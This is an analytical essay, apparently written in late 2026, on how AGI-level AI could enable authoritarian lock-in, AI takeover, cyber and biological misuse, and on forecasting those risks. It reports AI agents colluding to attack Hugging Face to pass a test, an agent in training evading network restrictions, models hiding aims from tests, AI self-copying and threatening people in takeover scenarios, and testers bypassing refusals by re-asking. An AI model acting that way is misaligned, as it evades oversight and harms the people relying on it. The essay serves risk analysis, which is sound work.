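Language models can already help a government identify its critics, but police still have to arrest them. Automated enforcement would add machines that block roads, make arrests and, if ordered, shoot. These machines would not have the family ties to protesters that can lead police to refuse orders. A regime with enough of them could survive protests like those that brought down the East German government.

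To last for generations, a regime must also survive the death of its ruler and the ambitions of its officials. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could solve these problems. A ruler could have AI systems learn his aims in detail, then store many copies of those systems. Digital information can survive indefinitely if computers keep checking it for errors, so the stored copies could correct later systems whenever they drifted from the ruler's aims. The paper argues that such an arrangement could last for millions of years unless something outside it intervened.

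That estimate assumes the regime can defeat or outlast every foreign rival, maintain its own hardware, and have AI that reliably does what the ruler wants. Developers can't yet guarantee that reliability, so a dictator who replaced his police with AI might still be disobeyed.

People are less likely to lose control of AI that obeys them reliably, but such AI is also more useful to a dictator. Safety research alone can't prevent lasting authoritarian rule. Somebody also has to decide whom the systems obey and which orders they should refuse.

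The political conditions needed to start such a regime are common. 80,000 Hours estimates in its article on power concentration that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Partial automation would already help those governments, because a police force that needs half as many officers can keep only the more loyal ones. But a government could remove people from the system entirely only if AI also replaced the administrators, engineers and supervisors, which would require AGI-level ability.

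### From a misaligned aim to AI that needs nobody

In an AI takeover, AI systems no longer serve any person. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as people do today. A person would have about as much chance of stopping them as an ordinary citizen has of stopping the US military.

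Reinforcement learning may teach a model to want high scores rather than what the developers meant the scores to measure. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI far more capable than people would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to avoid correction and acquire resources, as Omohundro argued in 2008.

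A capable system would also have a reason to hide its aims until it could act on them. Tests may not reveal them, because models can already recognise some tests and change their behaviour. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its research to the system, including training and checking its successors. Other companies and governments come to rely on it too. By the time anyone notices the problem, the system may control the tools needed to fix it.

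None of this strictly requires superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat them by outnumbering them and coordinating. Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, points out that the chips used to train one model could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. These AI workers would all have the same skills and possibly the same misaligned aim.

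Bengio expects that an AI system with the goal of surviving would copy itself widely and use persuasion or threats to influence people. It might try to eliminate people only after robotic manufacturing had reduced its dependence on them. Until then, it would need people to run the power stations that keep it operating.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used this dependence to define a milestone in Planned Obsolescence, and proposed that people forecast its arrival. The milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots and industry that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

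To pass the test, AI-run robots would have to maintain power lines and buildings, mine the pure quartz that chipmaking requires, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new data centres. The systems would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and, eventually, make scientific discoveries of their own. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036.

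The test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run every stage of chip production but human workers still did much of it, the AI population would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do this work and actually doing it to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers will want to automate as fast as they can.

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines three levels of automation and applies them to AI research and to the production of chips, power and everything else AI runs on. AI reaches "adequacy" when the work would continue without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when people only get in the way, as they do in computer chess. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, since the best tractors would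 stand idle without farmers. In April, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been totally shocked to learn that it already had.

Self-sufficiency is roughly adequacy in both research and production, so it is a good test of whether AI could survive without people. But it is a poor warning of takeover. Cotra notes that AI could control the world while still depending on people for physical work, as human rulers always have. It could also trick or force people into building what it lacks.

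### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method for training language models on human feedback. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) reported that he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. At that time he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026).

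In three lectures in Toronto that November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance of an eventual takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that no quantitative model supports such numbers and that any figure is someone's subjective opinion.

In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. These figures are reasonably consistent, since a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, followed by even odds of a takeover, gives a risk of about 17%.

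The biggest change since 2023 is in the expected timing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi quotes Christiano as saying that his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress. The recent developments that most changed his view were how well AI now does research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the news from Anthropic and METR about faster progress. METR's report also prompted the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward, so its warning and Christiano's are not independent.

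Christiano also thinks governments might fail to shut such a system down because it could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between them (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government ordered the data centres closed, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether rogue AI, an overreaching government or a dishonest company was to blame. Some would then defend the AI sincerely. Developers might also hesitate to stop because a rival could steal the model and continue without them.

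### Reasons to doubt a takeover

Steckler's main objection is that AI would face physical obstacles to overthrowing a government by force. It would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or persuade the armed forces not to fight. He argues that these obstacles compound and that removing them would take years, during which people would become more alert to the danger. He doesn't claim that any single obstacle is insurmountable.

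Multiplying the probabilities of overcoming each obstacle can make the whole chain seem less likely than it is, because the obstacles aren't independent. An AI good enough to design an autonomous factory would probably also be good at deceiving the people who inspect it. The AI also needs only one of Steckler's three approaches to work.

Cotra replies that physical bottlenecks, regulation and cultural resistance would probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. That is a reasonable guess about companies already trying to automate themselves, but we can infer little from it about armies. Steckler's argument is a good reason to doubt a military takeover within the next year or two. It is weaker against one in the 2030s, or against a takeover in which people do the physical work because they have been deceived or believe in the cause.

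Rival AI systems could also be an obstacle. Several companies would have powerful models, and people could use some of them to watch or fight the others. One defector among a thousand conspirators might be enough to expose a plot. The obstacle is serious if the systems have different aims, but much weaker if companies train them by the same methods or if most of them are copies of one model. For example, most of the agents active on the message board in July joined the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano thinks nobody has yet shown that weaker models can reliably supervise stronger ones, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

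The best reason for doubt is that nobody has shown that a current system has a coherent aim lasting for months. The July agents were trying to pass a test. According to the introduction to his lectures, Christiano himself thinks the attack resembled a takeover attempt but lacked two important elements, since the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Zvi adds that an agent might reject a takeover as too risky, or that people might notice in time.

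Christiano answers that training could supply the missing elements. Companies want agents that can carry out long projects, so they will reward persistence. An agent that has cheated to get a high score may also expect people to correct the score later, and so have a reason to keep control of the computers that record the score, and perhaps of the people who could intervene. This explanation of how a short-term aim could grow into a larger one is coherent but so far hypothetical. Experiments could test whether agents trained on longer projects go to greater lengths to protect their scores.

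People who believe in the danger sometimes argue that a model might be hiding its long-term aims, so not seeing any shouldn't reassure us. That is a fair warning about behavioural tests, but if we accepted it as a reply to every negative result, no evidence could count against the theory. Researchers would have to look for such aims in other ways, such as by examining a model's internal workings.

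Experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Antena 3 reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton doesn't consider 10% unreasonable. Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term path to extinction. Marcus has the stronger argument about extinction in the next few years, because AI would first have to meet something like Cotra's test. A takeover that leaves people alive has fewer physical requirements, so the case against it is weaker.

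### How much AGI-level ability does each threat need?

The table orders the threats by how much of people's work AI would have to take over, starting with the least. The order is a judgement, and the gaps between neighbouring rows are small.

| Threat | Whose cooperation AI would replace | Minimum AI ability | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by a head of state | soldiers and some officials | reliable guarding, policing and fighting | enough armed machines, built to obey one person |
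| New weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence | scientists and engineers | expert research in a few fields, perhaps beyond human level | sensors, factories, tests, and physics that permits it |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | police, administrators and their supervisors | expert ability across most of the state's work | obedient AI and no foreign rival able to intervene |
| Gradual loss of influence | workers, taxpayers and officials | cheaper than people at most work | years of wide adoption that voters don't reverse |
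| AI takeover | almost everyone, eventually | expert or superhuman ability in most fields, plus a lasting misaligned aim | access to force or to human allies, and self-sufficiency before extinction |

A coup by a company's leaders would belong lower in the table, because they would have to acquire an army or control one that the state had already automated.

Parts of several threats could arrive before AGI-level AI. Armed drones that need fewer operators would reduce the number of soldiers a ruler has to persuade. A developer could hide a simple loyalty in a language model today, though a thorough audit might detect it. Employers could stop hiring beginners in some professions while still needing experienced staff, leaving fewer people to replace them. A nuclear power could overestimate a rival's AI at any time.

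## What changes if AGI-level AI arrives quickly or slowly?

If AGI-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a few companies will have it, and legislatures, armies and safety researchers will have had only a year or two to prepare. If it arrives around 2050, they will have had more than twenty years, but by then the dangerous abilities of earlier systems will have spread to many governments, companies and criminals.

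Faster progress concentrates power by turning the same lead in time into a larger lead in ability. Suppose the leading developer is always six months ahead of everyone else, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months. The leader's models can then complete tasks twice as long as anyone else's can. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same six-month lead means tasks eight times as long. Defenders gain nothing from the faster pace, because each new ability still reaches other people six months after it first appears, and new abilities now appear three times as often.

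The table assumes that the lead stays at roughly six months. It could shrink if rivals steal a model or copy its methods, or grow if the leading developer uses its AI to speed up its own research.

| Threat | If AGI-level AI arrives quickly | If it arrives slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power by people who control the best AI | grows, because few others have comparable systems and the law has not caught up | shrinks if courts, rivals and the press get strong AI too |
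| AI takeover | grows, because researchers have little time to understand the systems | shrinks if researchers use the time well, though there will be more robots to take over |
| Attack on a rival's AI project | grows, because the loser expects to fall behind for good | shrinks, but the rivalry lasts longer |
| Cyberattack and biological weapons in the hands of small groups | shrinks in relative terms, because less time passes before far stronger systems exist | grows, unless defences improve as the tools spread |
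| Fraud and surveillance | changes little in the short run | grows as the tools become cheaper |
| Gradual loss of influence | has less time to develop beforehand, but could follow quickly | grows over years of adoption, though voters have time to object |

The row on AI takeover is the hardest to judge because slow progress would also give companies time to build the robots and automated factories that AI would need for a takeover and does not yet have. Extra years therefore help only if people learn to control AI faster than they put such machinery under its control.

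### How one hacking ability spreads

Claude Mythos Preview completely took over "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network, in April 2026, which gives a starting date for tracking the spread of this ability. Anthropic kept the model's weights private, but the ability will become much harder to contain once somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do the same.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones released earlier. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tests of particular hacking skills, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for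 most of 2025.

Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index. For hacking alone, the October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. A year earlier, Epoch AI estimated that frontier performance takes 6 to 12 months to reach a single top-end gaming card costing under $2,500. Adding these lags to April 2026 gives the dates below.

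| Where the ability would appear | Lag | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, by Epoch AI's general lag | 4 months | August 2026 |
| Open-weight model, by AISI's lag on hacking | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 |
| Open-weight model, by Epoch AI's lag on hacking | 6–7 months | October–November 2026 |
| One gaming card, by Epoch AI's lag | 6–12 months | October 2026–April 2027 |

The earliest of these dates was probably too early. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 and found it the strongest open-weight model so far at hacking, but still far behind the leading American models. GLM-5.3 came later, and its six-to-seven-month lag puts it close to the April jump but doesn't show that it has made that jump. None of these tests shows an open-weight model completing all 32 steps of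 "The Last Ones".

The wait may be longer this time. AISI describes the gains by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has seen, and warns that its measured lag can't predict when open-weight models will match them. General benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied in full to Epoch's four-month lag, the date would move from August to about December.

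### Could a laptop run it in five years?

One suggestion in July 2026 was that a laptop might run such a model within five years. The gaming-card estimate points to an earlier date, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Its data end in August 2025 and come from exam questions and ratings of chat answers, not from 32-step attacks. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

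If we pessimistically triple the upper figure from one year to three, a gaming card would match Claude Mythos Preview in April 2029. If laptops took another two years to match that card, they would do so in April 2031, just within the five years. They would be running a smaller model of equal ability. The suggestion would be wrong if long attacks need a large model, however well people train smaller ones, and nobody has ruled that out.

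A criminal doesn't need to run the model on a laptop, though. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can rent a server to run it. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but they got round this by asking again. A laptop does offer more privacy, because no hosting company can notice what its owner is doing.

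### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She uses the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding models' parameters and requiring safeguards.

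Toner's objection starts from the fact that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching what last year's best model could do gets cheaper. A government can therefore hope to watch the few companies at the frontier, but it can't expect to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach for long. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to search ever more people and would catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

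She concludes that defenders should prepare before the delay ends. They know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do, and they can use the months before then to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies and hospitals improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already made the broader case, urging governments to work on adapting to AI as well as on changing what AI can do.

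Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of an ability. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai did this when it held back GLM-5.3's parameters to finish its safety work. Forecasters can also lengthen a buffer by identifying an ability before it appears, so that defenders start earlier. If a hospital needs twelve months to replace its old software and the buffer is seven months, the hospital will be exposed for five months unless someone warns it at least five months before the frontier model comes out.

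A more recent finding suggests that defenders may have less time than the buffer implies. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in the browser's source code, where a capable model could use them to work out the original flaws. Defenders would ordinarily use the buffer to publish fixes, but doing so can show attackers where to look. The remedy is to get updates to users sooner.

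Toner says she wouldn't like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems. She excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Her case for resilience is therefore strongest if AGI-level AI arrives slowly, since a fast arrival would increase the threats she excludes more than the ones she covers.

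### When one safety measure worsens another threat

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, described five ways AI could go badly wrong in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, people could lose control of AI, a few people could take power, or AI could shift power from democracies to authoritarian states. The fifth is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up to a disaster with no single cause. Barak thinks a hot mess is the most likely way for the transition to AGI to go badly.

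He mainly argues that measures against one of these failures can make another more likely. Keeping the strongest models for trusted users makes it harder for a terrorist to get one, but it also leaves legislators, courts and journalists with weaker AI than the government they are supposed to watch. Publishing everything has the opposite effects.

Barak sketches how this could go wrong. Voters blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and bars new models from general release, so only the developers and the national security agencies can use the best AI. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other, and eventually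 one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Most of these decisions are defensible. The restriction on release addresses a real threat, but it also removes the outside scrutiny that might have calmed both governments.

He prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, along with strong AI for human overseers. He doesn't want to rely on AI systems refusing to help with a coup, partly because he thinks developers shouldn't build systems that decide for themselves when to defy a government. An AI monitor could instead read classified files that no outside official may see, report only what the rules allow, and then have its memory erased.

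That proposal depends on monitors that don't collude with the systems they watch. Barak argues that current models fail in "bounded" ways. They may misread a task or break a rule to finish it, but they don't secretly pursue an unrelated aim, so a model told to check another will generally do so. The attack on Hugging Face, which came to light just after his essay appeared, partly fits this description, since the agents were only trying to pass a test. But they were willing to sacrifice their own results for the group, which is much closer to collusion than he expected. The agents all had similar tasks, so the attack doesn't show whether a separate monitor would have joined in, but it is a strong reason to test this before anyone relies on such monitors inside a government.

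Barak expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as each AI system helps build the next, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. If it changes by 10% per generation, then after ten generations it will be either about a third of its original level or more than two and a half times as large. People could see which way it is going and change course if those generations took ten years, but they might not have time to finish the measurements if they took ten months. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink but regards this as unproven.

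Barak recommends wide access, and his employer sells access to its models. That is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it. The tension he describes is just as much of a problem for people who favour tight control.

### If adoption is slow, does the date matter?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal technology", expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that a new ability has little effect until companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and satisfied regulators. On this view, even if we knew when a laboratory would reach AGI-level ability, we would know little about when most people would notice the effects.

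Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. The risk depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from an ability, and society can influence that by becoming more resilient. The paper's example is automated tools that search software for flaws. These have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and paid for much of the development.

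They also argue that restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. Nuclear treaties rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. To stop an ability from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control what researchers may publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these restrictions could all fail at once, leaving a country that had relied on them with few other defences.

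Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. He agrees with them about jobs and growth but thinks AI's risks are abnormal, because AI gains dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He believes this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Thompson's side has gained better evidence since then. Older flaw-finding tools report a fault and leave an expert to work out how to exploit it, whereas Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole simulated intrusion. The Firefox result weakens the assumption that finding and fixing flaws will favour defenders. In July, a developer's own agents carried out the attack at Hugging Face, so the harm came before any customer adoption. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in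 a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

The same attack also supports the case for resilience. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face could not have done this if nobody had published the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan are still right about the economy as a whole, which AI has changed little so far. Their view is less convincing for AI companies, which adopt their own models almost immediately and have few regulators to satisfy. Faster AI research would happen inside these companies, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay it. Building resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at organising all three. Their advice is sound whatever the date, but if the work takes five years, it matters a great deal whether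 the danger is two years away or ten.

### Speed is partly a choice

How quickly AGI-level AI arrives depends on people's decisions as well as on the technology. In 2026, the leading companies showed that they could stop some of their work when they wanted to.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its September account, *Path to Astra*, says it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, after an agent in training had got around its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,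 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These are modest commitments from companies that say the whole industry may need to slow down. Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

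Opponents of a slowdown include President Donald Trump, who vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

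As of December 2026, the pauses look temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after its September announcement. At one doubling every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling. Only a much longer pause would noticeably change forecast dates.

The effect of a longer stop depends on who else stops. Suppose the leading American companies paused for six months and the developers of open-weight models carried on. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so they would roughly catch up. The next dangerous ability might then appear first in a model that anyone could download, with no adaptation buffer. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models would not help, since they don't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

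An international pause would avoid that problem, but someone would have to verify compliance. Barak notes that safety research can be hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and that a company might disguise training a model as merely running one. He also doubts that people would necessarily use the time. Governments responded to COVID-19 within weeks but have spent decades on climate change, and they could see AI as either kind of problem. His preferred reason for pausing is to let safety research catch up, and he thinks a pause that inspectors can verify should remain an option.

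It also matters what a company pauses. If it stops training, AGI-level AI arrives later. If it only stops releasing models, AGI-level AI still arrives on schedule but fewer people have access to it, which slows its spread to criminals and concentrates power in the company. Outsiders could easily mistake a pause in releases for a slowdown in development, because they would see fewer new products.

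The forecasts of AGI-level AI in 2027 assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They estimate what could happen if companies keep going, which is useful to someone deciding whether companies should. They can't be read as predictions of what will happen, partly because they affect that decision. If a warning about 2027 persuades governments to impose a long pause, AGI-level AI will arrive later than forecast, but the forecasters may still have been right about the risk.

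## How can one judge whether a threat is plausible within a few years?

A government can start ranking threats without knowing exactly when AGI-level AI will arrive. To decide this year whether to pay for DNA screening or better power-grid security, it needs only a rough idea of how likely each threat is over the next few years. Many people judge that likelihood by how ordinary a threat sounds, so they accept fraud and dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction.

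A common reply is that today's language models would have sounded like science fiction five years ago. *The Dangers of AGI*, the second part of the July 2026 LessWrong series, makes this point about a list of threats that includes hacked robot armies and weapons that surpass nuclear arsenals. It says such capabilities could exist within two to five years if the fast forecasts are right.

### What the science-fiction argument proves

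Sounding strange is a poor reason to rule out a threat. In 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, few people would have believed that a model would take over a simulated corporate network by itself in 2026.

But the argument doesn't make any particular threat likely. People remember language models because they arrived, and forget the striking predictions that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's about 2025 also failed.

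Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of every 100 predictions about technology come true within five years. Of those 20, 14 sounded like science fiction at the time, and so did 72 of the 80 that failed. A prediction that sounds like science fiction then has a 16% chance of coming true (14 out of 86), compared with 20% for predictions overall. In this example, strangeness counts slightly against a prediction, and most strange predictions still fail.

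In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a more serious mistake. He finds that many reasonable researchers hear that AI might kill everyone, decide that this is science fiction, and then dismiss much more ordinary dangers too. Carlini wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

Carlini ranks the dangers by how much models would have to improve before each became possible. In March 2025 he thought that huge numbers of personalised scams would need models hardly better than the existing ones, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. The extreme scenarios need AI that beats people at nearly everything. Doubting that such AI is coming is therefore not a reason to doubt that the scams are plausible.

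He describes the extreme scenarios as another point on the same spectrum. That is right about capability, but an AI takeover also requires a misaligned aim, which an AI doesn't automatically acquire as it becomes more capable. A person could expect enormously capable AI within three years and still think a takeover unlikely.

A failed warning is more informative if we know which part of it was wrong. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the risks of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and Carlini went on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, so he was right, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. GPT-2 was harmless only because it was not very capable, and the people who worried about later models had a point.

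A single event can also make a threat suddenly feel more plausible. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a LessWrong reader describes how they had found the arguments about extinction convincing for years but didn't quite believe them until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was good evidence that agents will break rules together to finish a task, but no evidence that AI could run factories or defeat an army, which a takeover that killed everyone would also require.

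### Four chances to multiply

A better way to judge a threat is to estimate its parts separately. The estimate needs a definite event and a deadline. "Terrorists will misuse AI" is too vague to assign a probability to, but "terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon that kills at least 1,000 people before the end of 2029" is specific enough.

Capability, access, intent (or a misaligned aim) and defences are all parts of a threat model. The event happens only if the first three are present in time and the defences fail:

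P(harm) = P(capability) × P(access) × P(intent) × P(defences fail)

The table uses invented numbers for an imaginary threat: a 50% chance of access, a 20% chance of intent and a 10% chance that defences fail.

| Version of the threat | Capability arrives in time | Access | Intent or misaligned aim | Defences fail | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs LLM-level AI, which exists | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
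| Needs AGI-level AI, slow forecast | 10% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Needs AGI-level AI, even odds | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Needs AGI-level AI, fast forecast | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.9% |

The forecasts affect only the AGI-level threat, where moving from the slow forecast to the fast one makes the harm nine times as likely. The other factors may be even more uncertain. If one expert thinks the defences would fail 2% of the time and another thinks 50%, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 25 even if they agree about when AGI will arrive.

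The table somewhat overstates the AGI-level threat because a capability that arrives late leaves attackers little time to use it. Suppose AGI-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, with every date before then equally likely. If it arrives by then, attackers will have it for about half of the three years on average. The 0.5% should then be nearer 0.25%, assuming the other figures describe three full years of opportunity.

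Each factor must also cover everyone who might cause the harm. If the 1% is one group's chance of success, and ten similar groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10%.

Few people can estimate all four numbers well, so researchers usually ask several experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. They give a best guess and a range for each part of a threat at several levels of AI capability. When a new model comes out, anyone can look up the estimates for its level. The method also includes a simulated study that replaces the experts with language models. This is quicker, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

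### Why the factors affect one another

The formula is exact only if each number assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. For instance, the second number should be the chance that somebody gets access if the capability exists. People often forget this and estimate each number as things stand today.

AGI-level AI could change all the other factors. Attackers might use it to get past defences that would once have stopped them. If that raised the chance of failure from 10% to 40%, the even-odds row in the table would come to 2%, which is more than the LLM-level threat. If defenders benefited more and the chance of failure fell to 2%, the row would come to 0.1%. The first result is twenty times the second, even though both assume the same arrival date.

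Access and intent can change too. A terrorist may be unlikely to get access to a new AI ability until open-weight models catch up. An easier attack may also attract people who would never have attempted a difficult one.

Defences can also fail together. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in a hundred. If a single flaw can disable both, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. This is a concern for a developer that uses copies of one model both to do the work and to check it.

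Dividing any threat into enough steps can also make it look impossible. Ten steps at 50% each give an overall probability of about 0.1%, whereas ten at 80% give about 11%. Cautious people tend to write down 50% when they don't know, but doing so for all ten steps implies near certainty that the threat won't happen.

How plausible a threat is depends on the choices people make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. Safeguards affect who can misuse a model, and careful training affects whether anyone loses control of it. He heads a company that builds AI, so he has an obvious reason to prefer this view, but it is correct. A 1% estimate of disaster applies under present policies, which people can change.

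### How much harm?

The four factors give the chance of a harm but not its size. Suppose the LLM-level threat in the table would kill 1,000 people and the AGI-level threat would kill 10 million. At a 1% chance, the LLM-level threat has an expected toll of 10 deaths. The AGI-level threat has an expected toll of 10,000 even at the slow forecast's 0.1% chance, so a government might sensibly spend more on it although it is less likely.

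*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how much AI could increase the risk of a bioterrorist attack. It supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that another study finds AI significantly helps in planning attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper puts this at around 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. If the increase of 0.5 percentage points accounts for all those deaths, the average epidemic would kill about two million people.

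Nobody knows the average harm well, and any error in it changes the expected toll proportionally. Assuming a large enough catastrophe can make a tiny probability look more important than everything else. Reporting the probability and the harm separately is safer, because readers can then see which one is responsible for an alarming total. The average also doesn't show whether people could recover afterwards, which matters a great deal for extinction or permanent dictatorship.

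### A forecast of biological risk

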